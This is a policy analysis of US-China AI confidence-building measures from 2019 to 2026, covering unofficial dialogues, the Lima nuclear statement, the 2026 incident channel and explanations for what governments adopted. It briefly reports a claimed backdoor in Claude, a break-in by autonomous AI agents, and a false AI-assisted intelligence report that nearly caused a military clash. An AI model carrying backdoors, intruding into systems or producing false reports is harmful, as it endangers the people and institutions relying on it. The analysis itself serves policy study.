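### Unofficial dialogues and the Lima statement

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a Brookings transcript of a public discussion among participants.

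R. David Edelman, a former American official who took part in such talks for seven years, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies", so they rely on outsiders to work ideas through. Officials can then adopt part of the result or walk away, with "total deniability". If he is right, the talks would leave few traces even when governments adopted ideas from them.

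The Lima statement is the best candidate for a government measure that a proposal helped cause. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the US and Chinese teams in an unofficial dialogue had agreed on human control over "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Seven months later in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both versions are narrower than the Western pledge of 2022, so the unofficial compromise could have shown the two governments what Beijing would accept.

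But the shared words are ordinary. Horowitz also spoke of "the decision to use nuclear weapons" in his CSIS interview, three months before Brookings published its account. Even earlier, just before the Woodside summit of November 2023, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The unofficial teams had been meeting privately for four years by then, so the published dates can't establish who had the idea first.

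Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said in January 2025 that its members were "proud" the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not claim that the team had caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation paid for much of the work, attributed the progress on nuclear weapons to a glossary of AI terms that the two teams published in August 2024. The official negotiations were many months old by then, and a donor has an obvious reason to credit his own project.

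As the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, Kahl created the office that Horowitz joined in 2022. In a circle this small, people know each other well enough to pass on an idea without anyone recording where it came from.

Governments have not visibly copied the dialogue's other products. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about accidents for which either country could have been responsible. In some of the games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team to handle an escalation that an AI mistake had started. This closely resembles the joint exercise in the catalogs, but no official version is known. The two governments have also not published shared definitions, although the glossary gave them a starting point. If the dialogue had strongly influenced policy, the ideas its members developed most fully would probably have got further.

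### Contacts before the 2026 agreement

Unofficial contacts were also frequent in the months before Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described a late-April trip to Shanghai and Beijing, where they argued for cooperation on loss of control and met officials privately. AI Safety in China reported that in May a scholar at the Tsinghua center proposed exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents.

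On August 25, less than four weeks before the New York talks, about 40 people attended a "Track 1.5" dialogue in Beijing, one that includes both officials and private experts. AI was one of several subjects, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The Asia Society, which had studied why the Geneva talks lapsed, co-hosted the dialogue.

These meetings may have made Beijing more willing to accept a channel, but they are less likely to have produced the proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the day after the New York talks that the proposal came from the American side. Xinhua mentioned Chinese government personnel at the August dialogue, but only figures from business and strategic circles on the American side.

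### Did any official cite a catalog?

No official is known to have publicly cited any of the three catalogs as a reason for adopting a measure. Bessent, who pressed for the incident channel, attributed Beijing's interest to events. He told Axios that the Chinese had not realized how powerful their own open-source models were, and cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, Brown reported.

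Officials seldom cite research when they announce a policy, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence that a proposal had no influence. The Political Declaration's endorsers are not known to have taken up the plan for exchanging test results that Shoker and colleagues published just before the first plenary, which is slightly better evidence that the plan didn't influence them.

### Familiar tools

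The simpler explanation is that diplomats would have used hotlines and declarations without the proposals. The United States and China already had a hotline between leaders from 1998 and a military telephone link from 2008. Days before the May 2026 summit, a senior Trump administration official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it had with China "in many areas", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

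Hotline proposals were often based on precedent. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024), for example, recommended looking to the 1963 hotline and a 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. A researcher and a diplomat who both borrow from the 1963 hotline will produce similar plans even if they have never read each other's work.

MacCarthy and Schonander apply similar reasoning to Lima. In their view, each government already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, little of the agreement can be credited to the workshop catalog, though their account may understate the difficulty, since Sullivan said the talks took more than a year. Governments were also already familiar with red teaming. Several AI companies worked with the White House on a public red-teaming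 event in 2023, the year the catalog came out.

The grades fit this account fairly well. Familiar measures such as declarations, talks and hotlines made progress, while governments did not act on the CNAS catalog's most distinctive ideas, including markings that show how autonomous a drone is. But those ideas are also harder to carry out, so their failure is only weak evidence that nobody in government read the proposals.

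The simpler account also leaves out the catalogs' possible role in persuading officials that an AI failure could look like an attack and would need a quick explanation. Someone has to persuade officials of this before they can adapt a hotline to AI. The catalogs began making that argument in 2021 and may have helped make it seem obvious by 2026, but such a diffuse influence would be almost impossible to document.

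### What would separate influence from coincidence

Matching wording is the easiest evidence of influence to find, but also the easiest to misread. Elmgren and Koh called their 2026 proposal "A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents", and less than three months after it appeared, the two governments agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for such incidents. The proposal could have influenced the final wording, but it cannot have originated the idea. The administration official had asked for a "channel of communication" before the Beijing summit began, and the proposal refers back to that summit.

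Unusual details shared by the proposal and the governments' procedures would be much stronger evidence that the proposal influenced them. Elmgren and Koh suggested three tiers of use for the channel, and a rule that incidents one state blames on the other be handled elsewhere. If the governments' procedures contained both, it would be hard to believe that the match was a coincidence. So far, where the governments' arrangements can be compared with the proposal, they differ from it. Elmgren and Koh suggested that the State Department might lead for the United States, but the Treasury has led.

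Testimony is most useful when the witness explains how an idea spread. According to the US Air Force's Air Education and Training Command, Horowitz said it was "not an accident" that NATO's AI principles closely resemble the Pentagon's, but he attributed the resemblance to common values. Allies with common values could write similar principles without one copying the other, so his remark does not establish that the Pentagon's principles influenced NATO's.

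An early draft of the Lima sentence with a note on its source, or a briefing paper that recommended a catalog to Bessent, would be even better evidence and could settle whether the proposals caused the measure in question. Neither government has published such a document for Lima or for the incident channel. On the available evidence, the catalogs probably had more influence on the REAIM texts than on anything the United States and China agreed with each other.

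## Why governments adopted some measures and left most

If the catalogs had little influence on what the United States and China agreed with each other, something else determined which measures advanced. Officials and analysts have offered at least eight explanations, each based on a real obstacle. But to explain the outcome, an obstacle must also distinguish the measures that advanced from those that did not. Chip controls, for instance, were in force both when talks failed and when they succeeded.

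### Rivalry

Many observers think rivals hold back from confidence-building measures because they don't want to help each other. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani of RSIS said that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage whatever the two governments agreed. American leaders also describe AI as a competition. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a safety slowdown in a September 2026 essay, but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

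If rivalry is the main cause, we would expect governments to share a measure with allies but not with rivals. Collaborative red teaming fits this pattern very well. American and British testers both attacked Claude's safeguards in 2024 and compared their findings, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is publicly known to have proposed doing this with the other. Difficulty can't explain the difference, because the work would be much the same with either partner.

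The incident channel of September 2026 is the hardest measure to explain by the level of rivalry between the United States and China, which had, if anything, intensified since the Geneva talks. Less than three weeks before the two governments announced the channel, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. The agencies described "malicious campaigns", probably carried out with "Chinese government awareness", and Beijing called the accusation groundless.

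A narrower and more plausible version of the argument is that rivals refuse only the measures that would help a competitor or slow themselves down. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. That would explain why they accepted a channel in 2026, but not the timing, since a channel would have been just as harmless in 2024.

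### Chip export controls

A week after Geneva, Harjani predicted in his RSIS commentary that American export controls would remain a source of friction in any later talks. He cited a Reuters report that Washington might extend them from chips to AI models. On this explanation, China withholds cooperation on safety until the United States eases its controls.

The Geneva meeting is the best evidence that export controls prevented agreement, since the Chinese delegation spent much of its effort on them and the meeting ended without a deal. But the controls were still in place six months later, when Xi accepted the nuclear statement in Lima, and in September 2026, when China agreed to the channel. The United States had kept the controls out of the New York talks, although Stanciuc describes them as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

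Harjani had also written that it is "impossible to fully compartmentalise" talks on AI from the rest of the relationship. The two governments have since separated the subjects well enough to agree on a few sentences, but he may still prove right if they try to run a channel every day.

Export controls therefore explain the agenda and mood of the talks better than the results of the talks. They also can't explain why the United States, which imposes the controls, declined to endorse the Paris statement in 2025 and the REAIM text in 2026.

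### The Chinese account of American conduct

Chinese officials and scholars describe the chip dispute as a matter of fairness. After Geneva, the Global Times reported that the delegation took a firm stance on American "restrictions and suppression". The language sharpened in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley by nearly matching the leading American models. Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

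Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, recounts this exchange in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), published before the New York talks. She argues that Washington asks to discuss shared risks while treating China's progress in AI as a threat in itself. She cites American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters, and possible security reviews of Chinese models. To someone who sees American policy this way, a request for information about Chinese models looks like another attempt to keep China behind.

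George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China considers the American "zero sum" mindset the main problem. China's demand for reciprocity follows from this view. Wang explains the demand by saying that if one country alone defines a reportable incident, the telephone line becomes a rope that country can pull whenever it likes.

Some American arguments for AI dialogue with China give Beijing good reason to be suspicious. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talks show the United States where China is going with AI and where it fails. Without them, she asked, how could Americans understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it"? *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported her remarks from a public event, so Chinese officials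 could easily have read them.

Xiao also criticizes her own government. She writes that Beijing had asked for serious technical talks but had not published an agenda by early September, so American proposals filled the gap. China has also restricted American products. Alibaba banned internal use of Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model.

The Chinese account explains well why Beijing wants an equal say in defining an incident. It is less convincing for the REAIM texts, since the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain hosted those summits and the United States itself declined to endorse the latest one.

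### Claims that nobody can check

Governments may also avoid measures they can't verify. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that an AI program that keeps an agreement looks the same from outside as one that breaks it. Wang applies this argument to AI accidents, since a foreign government would mostly have to take the reporting country's word for how serious an accident was.

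Opening the software to inspectors would create another problem, because an inspector who could confirm that a model had no military use would also learn a great deal about how it worked. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state. With AI, it may be hard to do both.

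Advance notice of training runs supports this explanation, since a rival could check little of what the notice claimed and neither country is known to have proposed one. Two other cases contradict it, though:

- The Lima statement is about as hard to verify as anything in the catalogs, and both presidents accepted it.
- Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft would be among the easiest to verify, because anyone nearby can see how a drone behaves. No government is known to have proposed them to a rival.

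Verification probably matters most when a government would act differently if it believed a claim. The United States has not changed its nuclear forces because of the Lima sentence, so a Chinese lie would have done it little harm. A notice that China was not conducting a large training run might persuade Washington to delay one of its own, and a lie would then do serious harm.

### Different ideas of risk and safety

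Ryan Hass, a former American official now at Brookings, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Sandia National Laboratories describes a deeper disagreement over how much authority the United Nations should have and which values AI rules should reflect. Lonergan adds that China also views AI risks as possible threats to the regime and the Communist Party. American and Chinese officials could therefore both say "AI safety" when one is worried about runaway agents and the other about forbidden political content.

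These differences do not seem decisive. If they were, governments would have to settle their terms before they could agree on a working measure. That fits what happened in Geneva, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for "incidents" without publishing a definition of an incident or even using the same name for the technology.

But the gap in understanding had also narrowed by then. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, found the lab's results similar to his company's. In July 2026 Xi devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety. The remaining disagreement better explains why the channel lacks details than why there was no channel for two years. It could still cause trouble when an official has to decide whether to send the first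 alert.

Hass's explanation is easier to test than Sandia's, because better preparation could fix the problem he describes within months, while the disagreement over values that Sandia describes would last. If the Biden administration had held the second round of talks it discussed with Beijing in August 2024, the result might have shown which explanation was more accurate.

### Companies hold the models

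Xiao uses the term "expertise-authority gap" to describe how companies, universities and specialist groups know most about the newest risks, while governments make policy and manage national crises. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) go further, arguing in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules.

If this is right, governments will make progress on measures they can carry out alone and get stuck on those that need information from companies. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, for example, OpenAI had the facts and no law required anyone to pass them on to Beijing. Harjani made the same criticism of the alert system in September, saying that it was missing private companies.

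The joint testing of Claude and o1 is the clearest exception. It depended entirely on companies, yet Anthropic and OpenAI gave the American and British institutes early access. Some measures that needed only governments also made little progress. Armed forces, for example, decide for themselves how much to publish about their legal reviews of weapons, and most still publish little.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, considers the obstacle real but overstated. Because commercial companies develop AI, some of its standards and testing practices are already public, and an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons program. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that the delay can also start with governments. It thought key groups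 might not take up proposals to slow frontier development until Washington or Beijing made the subject a priority.

### No alarming incident

The Cold War examples suggest that governments need a scare before they adopt such measures. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the Incidents at Sea agreement followed years of collisions. Wang makes the same argument about AI, linking the incident channel to an operation in which American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship. According to The Straits Times, a source told CNN that the AI-assisted report behind the operation was "entirely false" but "almost started a war".

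The channel best supports this explanation because it addresses the kind of danger that had just appeared. Experts from both countries explicitly made this connection. Three days before the New York talks, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported their warning that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

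But Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in may only have made it more urgent. No comparable AI accident is known to have led to the Political Declaration, the Bletchley text or the Lima statement.

At least one scare has also failed to produce a measure. The Russian fighter's harassment of an uncrewed American aircraft was the kind of incident the CNAS drone rules were meant to prevent, but the United States is not known to have proposed such rules to Russia or China.

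### Changes of government

Jake Sullivan blames the end of the Geneva dialogue on the Trump administration's lack of interest, and the Asia Society blames the dialogue's dependence on staff who leave with a president. Both explanations imply that work stops when a government changes. The Political Declaration, whose working groups stopped after January 2025, is the clearest example.

The same administration nonetheless kept the American institute in the allied testing network, renewed the promise of human control over nuclear decisions, and revived the AI dialogue with China in 2026. China's choices are even harder to explain by a change of leadership, because Xi was in charge throughout. In less than two years, his government apparently endorsed one REAIM text, declined the next, and then accepted the nuclear statement in Lima.

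A change of government can therefore explain when a measure stopped, but it explains little about which measures governments chose. The incident channel may be vulnerable to such a change because it has so far depended heavily on Bessent.

### Words cost less than working measures

Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm decide to launch a nuclear weapon, as CNAS expected in 2021. If uptake depends on the burden on governments, declarations should get further than hotlines and joint tests, as they did between the United States and China. This explanation fits the uptake table better than any other.

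The ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms and the A Coruña text are exceptions, because each required only a statement, yet neither the United States nor China endorsed them.

One plausible reply is that those words had political drawbacks. The United States might have disliked endorsing a text written by others, and a ban on platforms might have ruled out something a military wanted to build. But this reply makes the explanation hard to disprove, because any refusal can then be put down to the measure being too burdensome. The explanation is easier to test if we estimate in advance how many staff a measure would need, what it would reveal, and what it would forbid. By those criteria, the incident channel would be a small burden, since it needs two offices and a short form, yet on December 5 neither government had named an office.

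How little a measure requires of governments also can't explain when they adopt it. China agreed at the 2024 Lima meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though this statement would have required no more of it in 2022.

### Geneva in 2024, Washington in 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a channel they had not set up after Geneva. At least six other things had also changed since Geneva, which limits what the comparison can show about why they agreed. Much had stayed the same, including the dispute over chips, the Chinese leader and the American refusal to discuss export controls.

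| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York and Washington, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | No known break-in by autonomous AI agents | The Hugging Face break-in and the cargo ship report |
| Model capabilities | Chinese officials treated extreme risks as remote | American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades |
| Leaders' interests | Biden was six months from an election | Trump and Xi were holding the second of four meetings planned for the year |
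| Venue | A separate meeting of mid-level officials | Trade talks led by a Treasury secretary and a vice premier |
| Chips | China protested against the controls | The United States excluded the controls, and China went ahead |
| American request | An exchange of views, with no deliverables | A system for notifying each other of serious incidents |

**Model capabilities** are the most persuasive of these changes. According to Chow, concern rose in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, because the model had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The presidents agreed to a dialogue the following month. Singer writes that Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent's department was also helping the 11 largest banks fix their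 vulnerabilities. This would help explain why a finance minister took charge of AI diplomacy, and why the two governments agreed on something suited to cyber accidents before anything suited to drones.

**The American lead** may have mattered too, though people disagree about how. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. Wang thinks the talks happened because the gap had almost closed. He cites a public ranking based on people's votes on models' answers, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464. A 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 55 percent of the time.

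Both could be right if Washington believed it was ahead but might not be for long. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil studied cases including weapons that change the weather and found that early limits on a new technology appeal only to unusually farsighted states that suspect their lead will be short. But the theory is about limits, and the channel imposes none. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is also nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts for a president worried about losing his country's lead.

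The trade talks gave Washington and Beijing other reasons to keep meeting. When they met in New York, their tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths were due to expire on November 10, Stanciuc reported. They were also negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Beijing could gain something from those talks even if chips were excluded, whereas at Geneva the Americans had nothing else to offer. Wang adds that the trade framework gave the AI dialogue a regular schedule. The R Street Institute objects to the arrangement, arguing that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

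**Keeping chips off the agenda** does not by itself explain the agreement. American officials had also refused to negotiate over chip controls in 2024, and their position had hardly changed since, but China no longer let that refusal stop an agreement. Fear of powerful models, the prospect of tariff cuts and Xi's wish for a good summit could each explain China's shift.

The comparison is much less exact because the United States went to Geneva to exchange views and is not known to have proposed an incident channel there. China may therefore never have refused one. Xi reportedly saw the need for such a channel at Woodside in 2023, so the two countries may have had none in 2024 partly because nobody pressed for it.

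Even so, the comparison weakens the strongest forms of several explanations. Rivalry, the chip dispute and the lack of agreed definitions were all still present in September 2026, so none of them makes agreement impossible. A lack of trust doesn't make it impossible either. Sun Chenghao, also of the Tsinghua center, told Lim and Kok that the alert system doesn't require trust, only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable. The comparison does much less to weaken the idea that verbal commitments are easy to make because they require little of governments, since the channel so far consists only of words.

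One new result can't show which of the six differences was responsible, since any one of them or any combination could have caused it. Other episodes rule out some of the simpler explanations. Trump was president throughout 2025 and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk, so his arrival alone was not enough. In Lima, they agreed on the nuclear statement without trade talks as the venue or a known AI accident to prompt it, so neither is necessary for a stated measure. Whether a working measure needs either is unknown because the channel isn't working yet.

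### Limits that remained after September

Wang reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio played down the agreement soon afterward, saying the AI hotline was still a concept. Three developments since then suggest that the two countries have agreed on little beyond the channel itself.

The American rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been using such chips in overseas data centers without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The US government evidently thought that the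 advice did not apply or that the dialogue could continue despite the rule. Keeping chips out of the talks had left the United States free to tighten the controls at any time.

In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This makes American support unlikely for the UNIDIR expert group, or for any other measure that gives many countries a say in how the United States develops AI, though it does not rule out a direct line between Washington and Beijing. China wants more countries involved, so the two governments still disagree about who should write the rules.

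The accusations of copying also persist. They make technical exchanges harder, because detailed test results contain the kind of model answers that the Chinese companies are accused of training on. An American official might reasonably share a test's design with Beijing but withhold the transcripts.

In his November speech, Bessent said "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries, The Straits Times reported. The trade truce that helped bring them together now runs until January 10, 2027, according to Ng. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could suffer for reasons unrelated to AI.

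### The case for declining some measures

Governments may also have been right to refuse some of the proposals. The R Street Institute argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing that limits American development, and it cites two treaties as evidence.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers, including Japan. Japan later left the treaty and built what it wanted, which put the other navies at a disadvantage because they had planned around the limits for years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. According to the commentary, both agreements hurt the countries that kept them.

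The naval example is the weaker comparison to AI, because Japan had to give two years' notice and other countries could see battleships being built. The Soviet program is closer, since other countries could not see it. But both treaties limited weapons, which most confidence-building measures do not. R Street Institute accepts this distinction and supports a crisis channel, citing the Moscow hotline. Its argument is a good reason to be careful about promising to pause a training run if a test goes badly, but not a reason to refuse a crisis channel.

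The danger of revealing secrets also applies to other measures in the catalogs. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that in some fields, learning to test for a dangerous ability is close to learning to build it. He suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability. One that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. The principle is sensible, but officials will rarely have such numbers before they decide, and a country that is behind may gain more capability from a technique than the country that shares it.

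Singer would instead limit sharing by subject. He would let the two countries discuss how to organize a red team, but not the prompts their testers use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biology knowledge they feed into models. By that standard, the two governments have good reason not to exchange their biology test questions, and sharing enough about evaluations to earn a higher grade would not always be an improvement.

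False trust is harder to guard against. If the incident channel carried no reports for a year, American officials might conclude that Chinese laboratories had had no serious accidents, when Beijing had set a higher threshold for reporting or the laboratories had told no one. If they then watched less closely, the United States would be worse off than if it had no channel.

Sheehan argues that the talks should not depend on trust. A long technical conversation can show whether Chinese officials understand a risk and have worked on it, but not what they intend to do. This distinction is useful to the experts taking part, but presidents who want a success to announce may be less careful about it.

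Neither danger is a good reason to leave out rules for drones. A rival could exploit a rule on minimum distances, but it could exploit rules for crewed ships in much the same way, and the two countries already have agreements on those. A distance rule would also reveal far less than a set of test results, and each side could check with binoculars whether the other was following it.
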